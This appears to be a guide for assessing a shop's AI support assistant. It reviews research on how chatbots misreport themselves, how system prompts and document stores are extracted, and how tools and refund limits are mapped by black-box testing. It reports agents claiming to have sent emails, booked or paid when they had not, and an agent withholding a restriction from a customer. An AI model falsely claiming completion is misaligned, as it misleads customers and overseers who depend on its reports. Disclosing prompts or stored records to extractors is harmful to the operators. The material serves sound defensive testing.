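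Staff should run the same search on the live site's page code, in case its settings differ from the staging copy's. They should repeat both checks whenever the vendor updates the chat window or the shop enables a new tool, because either can add data to the page without changing anything a customer would notice.

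## What the assistant's answers disclose, and how far to believe them

After examining the public pages and the browser traffic, a tester can ask the assistant about itself. The answers are easy to get, but some are false.

### Plain questions to more than 170 assistants

In June 2026 Akamai published a survey of public chatbots on more than 170 websites. The sites came from Cisco's list of 500,000 popular internet domains, and dozens ranked in the top 100,000. Akamai included only chatbots from outside vendors because it expected them to have better default protection than chatbots companies had built themselves, and it wanted a cautious estimate. It sent single, plain questions with no follow-up and did not try to extract system prompts or trick the model.

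| Subject of the question | Share that succeeded | What the successful replies contained |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Tasks, product areas or examples of help |
| What it may not do | 40% | Kinds of request it refuses |
| Whether it can search documents | 54% | "Yes" in every case |
| Whether content flows in from ticketing or documentation systems | 56% | "Yes" in 37% of them |
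| Whether it has access to private data | 73% | "No" in every case |
| Whether it can act through connected systems | 45% | "Yes" in 24% of them |
| Which tools it has | 50% | A list of tools or something similar |

The figures for incoming content and private data cover only some of the assistants, and Akamai asked a smaller group to list their tools. The question about incoming content matters because an outsider might be able to get text to the model by writing a support ticket.

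In replies about forbidden requests, assistants typically named sensitive data, internal systems, unauthorised actions, and legal or financial advice. At Harrow Lane, the assistant might mention discount codes and other customers' orders, which would reveal two of the nine restrictions in the answer key.

A success in this survey often means only that the assistant answered. The tool question succeeded in 45% of cases, but only 24% of those replies confirmed that the assistant could act, so about 11% of the assistants asked (45% × 24%) confirmed having tools. The same calculation gives about 21% for incoming content. For document search, every successful reply was a yes, so the success rate needs no correction.

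Akamai had no correct answers to check the replies against, so nobody knows how many were accurate. Suppose 100 assistants received the tool question and 11 said they had tools. If 30 had tools, the 11 could be 9 true claims and 2 false ones, and the question would have missed 21 assistants with tools. If only 10 had tools, the 11 could be 8 true claims and 3 false ones, and the question would have missed 2. The survey can't show which case is closer to the truth.

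Akamai calls its results a lower bound because a patient attacker would ask follow-up questions and build on the answers. That is a fair description of how much assistants will disclose, but some of what they disclose may be wrong. Akamai also has a reason to present every answer as exposure, because it wants to sell its filter. Many of the replies in the 85% were probably what a customer needed to know.

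### Why an assistant can be wrong about itself

The model can copy a correct answer from its tool list or system prompt, but it may also draw on retrieved help articles or on text about other companies' customer service in its training data.

A Harrow Lane customer might ask whether the assistant can book a courier to collect a return. The model might say yes, because support staff at many shops can do this, although none of its eight tools books couriers. If the customer asks about refunds, it might repeat a sentence from a help article saying that the money reaches the card within five working days. A tester who concluded from this reply that the assistant can pay refunds would be right about Harrow Lane, but the reply is poor evidence, because an assistant with no refund tool could repeat the same sentence from its own shop's help article.

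Fast Company recounts two cases in which a chatbot overstated what its company would do for a customer. In late 2023, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its sales chatbot to agree to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar. Air Canada's chatbot described a discount procedure that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website. A tester who believed either chatbot would have recorded an authority that the company never meant to grant. Such false claims are still worth reporting to the operator, because the company may have to honour them.

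Assistants also deny things that are true. None of those in Akamai's survey said yes when asked whether they had access to private customer, employee, payment or business data. Akamai's researchers looked more closely at some of them and concluded that sensitive information must exist for the assistants to do the tasks they had described. Harrow Lane's order lookup, for instance, returns details of a customer's purchase. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because a model could take it to mean "Will you show me other people's data?" A question that gets the same answer from every assistant doesn't help a tester tell them apart.

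Models can be wrong even about who made them. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 41 commercial models, and 11 of them (26.8%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The researchers then tried other approaches, but six of the 11 never gave the right name, and three gave it only when confronted with technical details of the service they were running on. They attribute these errors to training on text written by other companies' models.

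### The McDonald's and Chipotle screenshots

Screenshots of a chatbot's answers are weaker evidence than the answers themselves, because anyone can edit an image. Posts that spread on LinkedIn and Instagram in 2026 claimed that McDonald's support assistant would debug code for free. According to Fast Company, the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. An unnamed source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent.

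A nearly identical story had circulated in March about Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. A company spokesperson called the viral post "Photoshopped" and denied that Pepper used generative AI or could write code. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers did get answers to coding questions from Pepper, that two of them built software that used its connection, and that Chipotle then changed the product to prevent this.

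Gizmodo interviewed one of those developers but does not report testing Pepper. Still, if Chipotle did change the product for that reason, its blanket denial is hard to accept. The viral image may also have been faked even though the chatbot could write code, so proving the image false would not settle whether it could.

A tester's own screenshots have the same weakness. Harrow Lane should ask for full transcripts that include the time and the session, and compare them with the vendor's logs.

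### When to accept a claim

A tester should report an assistant's claim about itself as fact only if other evidence supports it, such as documentation that names the shop, page code or traffic, or what the assistant does with a test order. Hearing the same claim in several sessions is not enough, since the six models that always named the wrong developer would have passed that test.

Applied to four replies that Harrow Lane's assistant might give, the rule works like this:

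| The assistant's claim | Other evidence | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| It can email a transcript | The email arrives in the tester's mailbox | Confirmed tool |
| Refunds take five working days | A help article has the same sentence | Probable knowledge source; no evidence of a refund tool |
| It can book a courier | None | Unconfirmed statement |
| It has no access to customer data | It gave the delivery date of a test order | False statement |

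Searching the shop's public pages for the wording of a reply takes a minute and often shows where the reply came from. Precise details that aren't public, such as the internal name of a function, deserve more weight than general phrases, but they still need other evidence to back them up.

If the assistant denies having a refund tool, the tester should record the denial and leave the question open until the operator checks it against the software.

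### How researchers score a recovered system prompt

A tester's most ambitious question is what the assistant's system prompt contains. The answer may run to several pages, and any line of it could be wrong.

Researchers try to recover a model's prompt in several ways. They may ask for it directly, ask the model to restate its instructions in a different language or format, claim some authority to see them, or work towards the request over several messages. They may also reconstruct the prompt from ordinary replies without ever asking for it. Success rates are hard to compare because each team decides for itself what counts as a recovered prompt.

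Zheng and colleagues report success with all 41 models they questioned. They had no copy of the true prompts for most of these models, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts with the same method, and attempts with different methods, produced texts similar enough in meaning. Thirty-three of the models met this standard after a single request to describe their own instructions.

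The researchers then graded what they had obtained. One model, Grok (2% of the total), produced actual prompt text. Another 29% gave a detailed description with specific rules. The remaining 68% gave only a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless, so the headline figure of 100% consists mostly of weak paraphrases.

The 41 models may not all have had a hidden prompt. The team reached them through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and developers who use such services normally supply their own system prompt. A model without a hidden prompt could still describe how its training taught it to behave, and it would probably give much the same description each time.

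Some evidence suggests that agreement is a useful sign when a real prompt exists. In controlled tests with known prompts, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the agreement score and the recovered text's similarity to the actual prompt. Their extraction from Grok scored 0.89 for similarity to the prompt that its developer, xAI, had published, where 1 means identical in meaning. For two coding assistants with public source code, the best scores without borrowed methods were 0.87 and 0.67. However, the researchers acknowledge that for models without a public prompt, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

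Even researchers who have the true prompt can misjudge how closely an extracted version matches it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, using an instruction that tells an agent to read a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. They compared it with a refusal, which told the agent not to do any of these things, and a paraphrase, which kept most of the original meaning but changed the wording and layout. On ROUGE-L, a common measure of the words that two texts share in the same order, the refusal scored 84 out of 100 and the paraphrase scored 27. Even BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, scored the refusal higher, by 97 to 87.

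The same mistake would be serious in a refund test, because "refund orders up to $75" and "never refund orders up to $75" share almost all their words but mean the opposite.

Li and colleagues propose scoring recovered text by how many of the prompt's key terms it contains, including tool names and rules. In one example, a stock-control bot for a large retail warehouse, their method recovered all three tools and the rule to check expected demand when stock falls below 10 units. The recovered text scored 100%, but it also listed eight considerations that are not in the real prompt, among them supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. The score measures recall but not precision, so these inventions did not lower it.

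That example was much better than average. Across 150 prompts, the team's method recovered 31% of the key terms, compared with 20% for the best of five earlier methods. In a separate test with a simple earlier method, recovery fell as the prompts grew from about 100 tokens (word fragments) to more than 4,000, and fell further when software hid everything except the model's final answer. All these chatbot tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

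### Which models disclosed a planted secret

Testing for an exact match avoids the scoring problem. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in a short system prompt and instructed each model never to reveal it. They tested the 363 models on OpenRouter's list in early October 2026, after removing duplicates. An AI agent, which a researcher steered for much of the campaign, tried to get the code from each model. An attempt counted as a success only if the complete code appeared in a reply.

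The agent obtained the code from 296 models, or 82%. It failed with 50, and 17 could not take part, for instance because they produced only audio. Leaving those 17 out raises the rate to 86%. These are some of the results for well-known developers:

| Developer | Disclosed the code | Did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 |
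| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash | None |
| Mistral | Large, Medium and Small models | None |

Most of the newest models from the four largest American developers in the table kept the code secret. But later versions are not always safer, since GPT-5 kept it secret and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 disclosed it. Two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, also disclosed it. A shop that runs its support chat on an older or cheaper model should expect a determined visitor to get at least part of the system prompt.

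The 82% is the share of models that disclosed the code at least once, not the chance that a single attempt will succeed. That chance was very small for the most resistant models. In the last main phase, about 2,700 further conversations obtained the code from only one more model. More than half of the successful attempts involved a language other than English, but this partly reflects the order in which the team tried its methods, because it moved on to other models once one had disclosed the code.

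Serpa and colleagues limit what they conclude from a disclosure. The code had no meaning, and a model might protect a password or a customer's address more strictly. The tests also used models without the tools, retrieval and guardrails of a working shop assistant. A guardrail could block a reply the model would have given, while a software fault like the forged-message flaw in the Santa Barbara study could expose the prompt of a model that never disclosed the code. A model that kept the code might also disclose it under methods the team did not try.

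### How to tell a real prompt from an invented one

Harrow Lane can use the same idea on its staging copy by putting a random code in the system prompt, telling nobody on the blind team, and searching the transcripts for it afterwards. A 16-character code drawn from 62 letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so a model won't guess the right one. The code should be meaningless and not give access to anything.

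Finding the code proves that the model copied that part of the prompt, but the surrounding text may still include invented details. The shop should therefore score each claim in the recovered text separately. If the text lists seven of the nine real restrictions and five that don't exist, recall is 78% and precision is 58%. An overall similarity score would not show that five restrictions were invented.

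Blind testers have neither the code nor the prompt, but they can look for several signs:

- The same unusual wording appears in fresh sessions and in response to different methods.
- The text contains details that nobody could guess from the shop's website, such as a threshold or the title of an internal document.
- Long passages match a template that the chatbot's vendor has published.
- The claimed rules correctly predict what the assistant does in later sessions.

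Generic rules about politeness and safety are poor evidence that a disclosed prompt is genuine, even when they recur. If the testers know which model the assistant uses, they can ask that model the same questions without a system prompt. Any rule it still describes probably comes from its training. Even a genuine prompt may not give an attacker anything useful.

### Identifying the model from ordinary conversation

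That comparison depends on knowing the model, and the 11 wrong answers about developers show that asking the chatbot is unreliable. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tried to identify the model from its writing style instead. They had a small model hold ordinary conversations, many of them about customer support, with chatbots built on six known models and 40 system prompts. They then trained a classifier on the chatbots' word choice, punctuation and message length. The classifier picked the right model 98% of the time from a few turns of conversation.

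The classifier covered only six models, all small or fairly old by late 2026, and the researchers tested it on conversations from the same collection. If Harrow Lane's assistant ran on a seventh model, the classifier would still identify it as one of the six. A tester would need sample conversations from every plausible model, and more whenever a developer released a new one.

White and colleagues also built a system that needs no samples from the assistant under test. It compares two conversations and scores how likely they are to come from the same chatbot, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. They report its performance as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random pair of conversations from the same chatbot scores higher than a random pair from different chatbots. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system would get 1.

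On system prompts that were not in its training data, the system scored 0.77 from one pair of conversations and 0.94 from 50 conversations per chatbot. A score of 0.77 is modest in practice, because at a setting that wrongly matched just under 10% of different chatbots, the system recognised only 37% of true matches from one pair. With 50 conversations per chatbot, it recognised 76%, with 7% false matches.

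The team then tried the system on the public assistants of five airlines. To keep it from recognising a company, they removed the airlines' names, randomised the destinations and flight details, and dropped the first turn of each conversation. AUC was 0.867 at first and rose to 0.927 when the system combined 50 comparisons. This test shows only that the system could tell whether two conversations came from the same assistant. The airlines do not disclose their models, so the team could not check whether the system would name the right one. Differences in the airlines' policies may have helped the system, because the researchers' other tests suggest that it relies more on content than on style.

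The comparison system is most useful to an assessor for detecting change. Harrow Lane's testers could compare conversations from the first and last days of a test to see whether someone had altered the model or the system prompt in between. They could also check whether the staging copy behaves like the live site. Neither a match nor the model's name would reveal the refund limit, the tools or any line of the prompt, although the testers could use the name to look up published results such as those of Serpa and colleagues.

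### Identifying the model from its tool errors

An assistant's instructions can disguise its writing style. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) instructed five models to pretend to be GPT-4o. A conventional classifier based on writing style identified the right model in only 30% of trials across those five and GPT-4o itself. White and colleagues did not report testing their 98% classifier against this kind of deception, so the model behind an assistant with a strong persona might be harder to identify than their result suggests.

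Zhao and colleagues looked at tool calls instead, asking each model to pass awkward strings of characters to a tool with strict format rules. Models differed in how they broke the format and in how they tried to fix it after an error message. From the sequence of errors and repairs, the researchers identified the model in 96% of trials with 50 strings, 93% with 10 and 65% with one. Like White and colleagues, they had a fixed list of six candidates, and theirs were older models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

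The method works only if the tester can see the arguments the model sends to its tools and the errors that come back. A customer in a chat window normally sees neither. An outsider could use the method on a chatbot whose software sends raw tool calls to the browser, as the most popular plugin in the Santa Barbara study did, but only if the error messages were sent too. Software that cleans up the model's output before passing it to a tool may remove some of the differences. Harrow Lane's own staff can see both the arguments and the errors on the staging copy, though they could more easily ask the vendor which model it uses.

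## Mapping tools and scope from how the assistant behaves

A tester can check the assistant's statements about itself by watching how it handles requests. Suppose a tester asks Harrow Lane's assistant about a test order, and it correctly replies that the lamp arrived on Tuesday. That date isn't in any help article or in the model's training data, so the assistant has probably read the order record.

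A single correct answer could still be a lucky guess. If a shop delivers five days a week, a guess at an order's delivery day would be right one time in five. The chance of guessing right for all four orders is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625.

Four correct answers show that the model received the order details, but not how. The shop could have given it a lookup tool, or the shop's website could add a logged-in customer's recent orders to the model's input when the chat opens. On the staging copy, the tester can change a delivery date mid-conversation and ask again. If the assistant gives the new date, something fetched the order after the first answer. If it repeats the old date, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have reused its earlier answer.

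A request for confirmation also suggests what an assistant can do. An assistant that asks whether to create a return label can probably create one, although the next step might be a form or a member of staff. The tester can say yes on the staging copy and see whether a label appears. On the live site, where only the two read-only tools are open to testing, the tester should note the question and stop.

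| What the assistant does | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right delivery day for four test orders | It can read orders | The website added the orders to the chat |
| Asks for an order number and email address | A lookup that needs both | A habit from training, with no check behind it |
| Asks whether to create a return label | A tool that creates labels | A form or an employee completes the return |
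| Refuses to change the address on a dispatched parcel | A restriction | The model made up the rule |
| Sends a transcript that reaches the tester's mailbox | An email tool | The chat window sends transcripts without the model |

### Why a report of success is not enough

An assistant's statement that it has created a return label does not prove that it did. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors that agents make without being attacked, has a category for agents that report success after a tool returns a failure or an unknown result. In one of its examples, an agent tells the user that an email was sent after the email tool reported that sending failed. In another, the agent says it has submitted an order that is still a draft.

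Sometimes the agent never calls the tool. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that claimed to have sent messages, uploaded files or completed bookings without doing so. One agent clicked a payment button and reported seeing a notice that the payment was complete, though no such notice had appeared. After another click, it reported seeing the reservation details while the browser was still on the payment page.

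*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of what went wrong with their agents. The agent had misdescribed its actions in 10.3% of these reports and its tools or capabilities in 3.1%. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport ordinary tasks. The problem persists in newer models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic now tests its models for false claims of completion, and that OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the faults it sees in coding work.

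Testers should therefore look for the effect outside the chat, in a mailbox, on the order page or in the staging copy's payment records. Yao and colleagues score agents in a similar way, by comparing the shop's database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in, whatever the agent told the customer.

### How AgentEval explores an assistant

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentEval, a system that automates this kind of mapping. It can start a new session, send a message and read the reply, but it has no access to the system prompt, tool calls, logs or database records. Two of the researchers work at Genesys, which sells customer-service software and helped fund the work.

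One language model plans each session and another holds the conversation. Every session starts afresh, so nothing said in an earlier chat can affect the answers. The sessions follow this order:

1. In one capability session, AgentEval asks what the assistant can do and what information it needs.
2. In two ordinary-task sessions, it takes a routine request, such as a cancellation, through to the end.
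3. In one consistency session, it repeats an earlier request, sometimes in slightly different words, and checks whether the assistant asks for the same information and reaches the same result.
4. In the remaining sessions, the planning model reads the conversations so far and picks something they have not yet covered.

Akamai's survey used only single questions like those in the capability session. The ordinary tasks provide information that answers alone can't, because the assistant has to ask for details, apply its rules and either act or refuse.

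AgentEval used 12 sessions of at most six turns for three of the four agents in the study, where a turn is one message and its reply. The fourth, a banking agent, got 16 sessions of at most ten turns. One person could send that many messages by hand in a day, since the total is at most 72 for a shop and 160 for a bank.

An older tool, *TRACER*, works similarly and runs three sessions of eight turns by default. It first sends a few confusing messages to identify the chatbot's standard reply to messages it can't interpret. When that reply appears later, TRACER rephrases its message once and then changes the subject. A human tester can use the same method to tell a missing function from a badly worded request.

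### Turning the conversations into a graph

After the last session, a language model reads all the conversations and gives each turn two labels, one for what the customer did and one for what the assistant did. "What is your order number?" and "Could you give me the order reference?" get the same label because the assistant is asking for the order number in both.

AgentEval then builds the graph by going through each session in order. It adds a node for each new activity by the assistant, or adds one to the node's count if it already exists. When one activity directly follows another, it draws an arrow between them, or adds one to the existing arrow's count, and records on the arrow what the customer did in between. It also marks the first and last activity of each session. This step uses no language model, so the same labels always produce the same graph.

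Here is such a graph for four invented sessions at Harrow Lane that each begin with a return request. Two customers have a recently delivered lamp, one has a lamp that arrived two months ago, and one has a made-to-order table. The numbers are counts.

```
      [Ask for order number and email] (4)
            |                      |
      gives them (2)         gives them (2)
            |                      |
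            v                      v
   [Ask for reason] (2)    [Refuse and explain] (2)
            |
      gives reason (2)
            |
            v
 [Ask for confirmation] (2)
            |
       says yes (2)
            |
            v
 [Report label created] (2)
```

The left-hand path suggests that the assistant has a tool for creating return labels, and the fork suggests that it checks something about the order before continuing. The graph does not show what it checks. Both arrows out of the top node are labeled with the same customer action, and the two refusals share one node even though different rules caused them. The tester has to go back to the conversations and compare the orders to find the 30-day rule and the rule on made-to-order goods.

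Researchers who study business processes call this a directly-follows graph. Van der Aalst, who wrote a textbook on the subject, describes such graphs as simple to build and easy to scale, but prone to underfitting, meaning they allow sequences that never happened. Suppose a fifth customer changes a delivery address and the assistant asks for confirmation of that too. The two tasks now share the confirmation node, so a reader could trace a path that no customer took, from giving a reason for returning a lamp to changing an address.

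### Testing whether a step is required

In all the sessions above, the assistant asked for confirmation before it created a label. These sessions don't show whether it would create one without asking. Lin and colleagues call such a point a boundary, where a correct agent must check something before it continues. A tester needs more than one message to reach most boundaries.

AgentEval treats every node, arrow, starting point and end point in the graph as a possible boundary. A language model estimates how likely each one is to involve a check, and AgentEval keeps the 50 most likely. For each, it replays the customer's steps up to that point and then changes one of them. At Harrow Lane, a customer might say yes before the assistant has asked for confirmation, or ask for a label again after a refusal. Another model then reads the conversation and records a pass, fail or inconclusive result.

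### Results on four simulated agents

Lin and colleagues tested AgentEval on the airline, retail, telecom and banking agents of τ³-bench, a later version of the benchmark with the simulated shop. They compiled a list of each agent's documented behaviours from its policy and tool descriptions, much like Harrow Lane's answer key. A separate language model with access to the agent's source code and tool calls did the scoring, and the team ran everything five times.

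AgentEval's tests covered 95% of the documented behaviours of the airline and retail agents and 72% of the banking agent's, even though banking got more and longer sessions. The banking agent is harder to map because it works from a much larger body of text, roughly 700 linked documents (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026, *τ-Knowledge*). According to Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, the documentation for a public version of the benchmark, the agent must also find many of its tools in those documents and unlock them before it can use them. An outsider will not see those tools used without raising the relevant subject.

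Covering a documented behaviour is easier than identifying a tool, so the 95% doesn't mean that an outsider could list 95% of the tools. The retail agent in the first release of *τ-bench* had seven tools that change data and eight that don't, and an outsider who sees only the chat may not be able to tell one lookup from another.

The boundary tests gave these averages per run:

| Agent | Distinct boundaries | Confirmed faults | False-alarm rate | Inconclusive tests |
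|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 1.8 | 3% | 8% |
| Retail | 42.6 | 1.2 | 4% | 5% |
| Telecom | 38.8 | 3.2 | 4% | 6% |
| Banking | 42.4 | 2.4 | 7% | 12% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of tests the agent handled correctly that AgentEval marked as failed. Because the agent behaved correctly in nearly all the tests, a 4% rate means about two false alarms per retail run, compared with 1.2 real faults, so a person still has to check each reported fault. The boundary counts may also be slightly high, because the scoring model merged similar boundaries only when they clearly matched.

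### How much the method matters

The team also let AgentEval explore without the planned sequence of sessions. Coverage was slightly lower for three agents and slightly higher for the retail agent, so a tester who works through the tasks a customer might bring should learn about as much as one who follows the planned sequence.

The graph made more difference. For retail, AgentEval tested 42.6 distinct boundaries with the graph and 36.2 when a model wrote the tests from the conversations alone. Without the graph, the model repeated itself more often. For telecom the two figures were 38.8 and 38.2, a gap much smaller than the normal variation between runs.

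The first version of the paper reported larger gains. For the airline agent, coverage rose from 72% to 97% with the planned sequence, and the number of boundaries rose from 12 to 23 with the graph, but each result was a single figure with no measure of variation. In the revised version, which averages five runs, the boundary figures are 36.4 and 46.0, and most of the coverage gain disappears. The revised version also used a newer model for the tester, so repetition may not be the whole explanation. Still, anyone who maps an assistant once and compares the result with last month's map could easily mistake random variation for a change in the assistant.

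### Faults in the retail agent

AgentEval looks for faults such as an agent that cancels an order before the customer confirms, acts for someone it has not identified, or claims a change it never made. In retail, it found an average of 1.2 confirmed faults per run, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so some runs probably found none.

To learn what AgentEval misses, Lin and colleagues planted errors in the retail agent. They made eight versions with an error in the instructions and another eight with an error in a tool. On average, the tests exposed 7.8 of the eight instruction errors but only 3.4 of the eight tool errors.

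The second figure was low for two main reasons. The agent often inferred the right value from the rest of the conversation and ignored the wrong one from the tool. At other times it detected the error and passed the customer to a person, as its policy required, which left the test inconclusive. Both are good customer service, but they hide a broken tool from anyone who sees only the replies.

On the retail agent, the full run for ordinary tasks took 44 minutes and the one for boundaries took 36, including the exploration. That is short enough that a shop or a fraudster could repeat both runs after every vendor update.

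### What a simulation cannot show about a live shop

AgentEval needs to reset the agent to a clean state before every session, which a staging copy can allow. On a live site, a return label created in the first session still exists in the second, and that alone may lead the assistant to refuse the next request. The benchmark also supplied customer identities and orders, which an outsider would have to get by making purchases.

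On a live site, a guardrail may end a conversation after an odd message and leave gaps in the map. Memory of earlier chats or a change of policy between sessions would distort the map. All four simulated agents ran on models from one family. The team compared the scoring model's coverage judgements with a human expert's only for the airline agent.

Assistants that mostly chat about products may also give poor maps, because the method depends on recurring steps, such as asking for an order number and confirming an action, and open-ended conversations have few of them. The figures are a fair guide to what Harrow Lane could learn from its own staging copy, but they probably overstate what an outsider could learn from the live chat.

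### Working out which documents the assistant reads

Tools that change something can leave a trace outside the chat, but retrieval leaves only the answer. A tester has to infer the source from what the answer contains.

If the assistant's answer copies wording from a public page, that suggests the page is its source. If the assistant describes a procedure that no public page mentions, such as how staff decide whether a complaint deserves a goodwill payment, it may be drawing on an internal document or making the procedure up.

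When two sources contain the same fact, it is hard to tell which one the assistant used. Harrow Lane's help articles and returns policy both give the 30-day window, so an answer with that figure could come from either, or from the system prompt. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*. An agent asked about refund rules may search the product questions instead of the refund policy, or combine passages from both.

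The shop can test which of the four knowledge sources the assistant reads by adding a different invented detail to each one on its staging copy, such as a fictional cleaning product in the care guides and a fictional form number in the staff handbook. If the form number appears in a reply, the assistant has read the handbook. If it never appears, the assistant may still have access to the handbook, since it's possible that nobody asked a question that led to that passage.

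### How much of a document store an outsider can recover

Zang and colleagues went further and tried to reconstruct the contents of the sources behind an agent's tools. Their attacker can send ordinary requests through the public interface and read the final replies, but can't see the system prompt, the tool calls or the passages the tools return. The attacker knows roughly what the target tool is for, which an outsider could learn from a product page. In only one of the two settings, the attacker also has rough descriptions of the agent's other tools.

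The researchers built agents with ten tools each and tested six collections of text, including medical advice, marketing emails and legal material. Each collection held 200 records, and the attacker could send 200 messages. The averages were:

| Measure | With descriptions of the other tools | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Records recovered | 74.3% | 66.3% |
| Match in wording | 83.2% | 76.7% |
| Match in meaning | 90.2% | 85.5% |

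The last two rows measure fidelity, or how closely each recovered record resembles the nearest real one. They are averages over the records the attacker produced, so real records the attacker missed don't lower them. The wording score is based on ROUGE-L, which can miss a reversed meaning, as the tests by Li and colleagues showed.

With descriptions of the other tools, the attacker recovered 82% of the medical records but only 59% of the marketing emails. None of the collections consisted of a shop's policies, which may be easier to recover because they are short or harder because they are repetitive.

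Ordinary questions revealed much less of the text, even in large numbers. On the medical collection, 200 questions from a set written for medical exams reached 41% of the records, and 1,000 reached 53%. In both cases the wording matched the original by only about 21%, compared with 87% for the attack. Normal customers of a shop will therefore see fragments of its documents, but not the whole text unless they deliberately try to extract it.

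Larger collections are somewhat harder to extract. The share of records recovered held steady when the collection grew from 200 to 500 records, then fell at 700 and 1,000, because 200 messages were too few to cover everything. A staff handbook on complaints is probably short enough to cover in that many messages.

An instruction in the system prompt to reject such requests cut recovery of the medical records from 82% to 58%, while a filter for suspicious words cut it only to 77%. The attack also worked on three commercial platforms for building agents: GPTs, Coze and Dify. The researchers used private agents they had made, so these results don't show how well particular companies have configured their own agents.

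The attack never recovered records that the attacker's account had no permission to read, so permissions are the important question for Harrow Lane. If the back end returns only a customer's own orders, questions to the assistant won't reveal anyone else's. But the assistant can search the staff handbook for any visitor, so permissions don't protect its text. This arrangement seems to be common. Zang and colleagues examined 4,626 tools from three collections and found that 56.2% had no permissions of their own.

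### What stays invisible

Some tools leave no trace in the conversation. If Harrow Lane added one that flags customers who ask for many refunds, the assistant could use it in every session without changing its replies. Lin and colleagues give the example of a tool that silently changes a refund amount. If the assistant reports the amount the customer expected, a tester who reads only the chat cannot find the fault.

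The model may also know about a restriction and not mention it. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) compares two versions of an agent on a retail task in which a customer wants to return some items and cancel others. The shop's system could cancel a pending order only as a whole. One version told the customer this. The other, which had to write down its private reasoning first, noted the facts in that reasoning but asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the limit. A tester who talked only to the second version would have missed the restriction.

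Other actions are available only for some accounts or orders. A shop might offer store credit only to long-standing customers, or let the assistant change an address only for orders placed in the last hour. Two new test accounts with a few orders may never meet these conditions. The operator can fix this by creating a test account for each kind of customer the software treats differently, but a blind tester won't know which kinds exist.

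Tools can also fail without returning an error. Inspect Evals found that one tool in the original banking benchmark, used to report wrong interest payments, never saved anything. The agent could call it without an error and tell the customer that the report was on file. Even comparing the expected and actual databases would not have caught this, because the same code built both. An address change at Harrow Lane could fail in the same way, and the tester would find out only by checking the order page afterwards.

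A tester who sees no sign of a tool should report how many sessions passed without it appearing, and leave open whether it exists. After the blind round, staff can compare the report with the staging copy's log of tool calls. If the assistant used the store-credit tool in three sessions and the tester never noticed, the replies gave no sign of it. If the log has no such call, the tester never created a situation that called for the tool, though a longer test might have.

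## Establishing refund authority and testing stated restrictions

How much a shop could lose through an assistant's refund tool depends on which refunds the assistant can give. One assistant may be able to refund any order in full, while another can only give back $10 for a late parcel. After learning that the tool exists, a tester still has to find out which requests the assistant will grant, and whether software or only the model's instructions stop it from granting the rest.

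### The parts of refund authority

Refund authority has six parts: who may ask, which orders qualify, how much the assistant can pay, in what form, on what evidence, and when a person must approve. A shop can be strict about one and careless about another, so a tester should record each separately.

Few shops publish the instructions behind their assistants, but benchmarks do. A 2025 revision of *τ-bench* includes a corrected version of its retail policy in full. It covers the six parts as follows:

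| Part | The benchmark's retail policy |
|---|---|
| Who may ask | A customer whose account the agent has found by email address, or by name and zip code; the agent must refuse requests about anyone else |
| Which orders qualify | Pending orders for cancellation; delivered orders for returns and exchanges |
| Amount | No limit per order or per period |
| Form of payment | The original payment method for a cancellation; for a return, that method or an existing gift card |
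| Evidence | One of two accepted reasons for a cancellation; nothing for a return |
| Approval by a person | None; the agent transfers only requests that it has no means of handling |

Under this policy, the agent can cancel a pending order of any value and refund the total. The customer only has to confirm the order and say that they no longer need it or ordered it by mistake, and nobody can check either reason. Returns have no deadline. No real money is at stake in a benchmark, so its designers could leave out limits that a real shop would need.

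Like the Gorgias assistant, this agent pays back the difference when a customer exchanges an item for a cheaper one. A cap on the refund tool would not apply to that payment unless the shop also built it into the exchange tool.

A chatbot may have powers that it uses only when a customer asks. The benchmark's airline agent can give certain customers a certificate worth $100 per passenger after a cancelled flight, but its policy forbids it to offer one unprompted. A tester who waited for an offer would wrongly conclude that the agent could not give compensation.

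Policies also change between versions. The first policy forbids the agent from cancelling a pending order after modifying its items, but the version in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) allows it. A tester working from the older text would report a correct cancellation as a fault.

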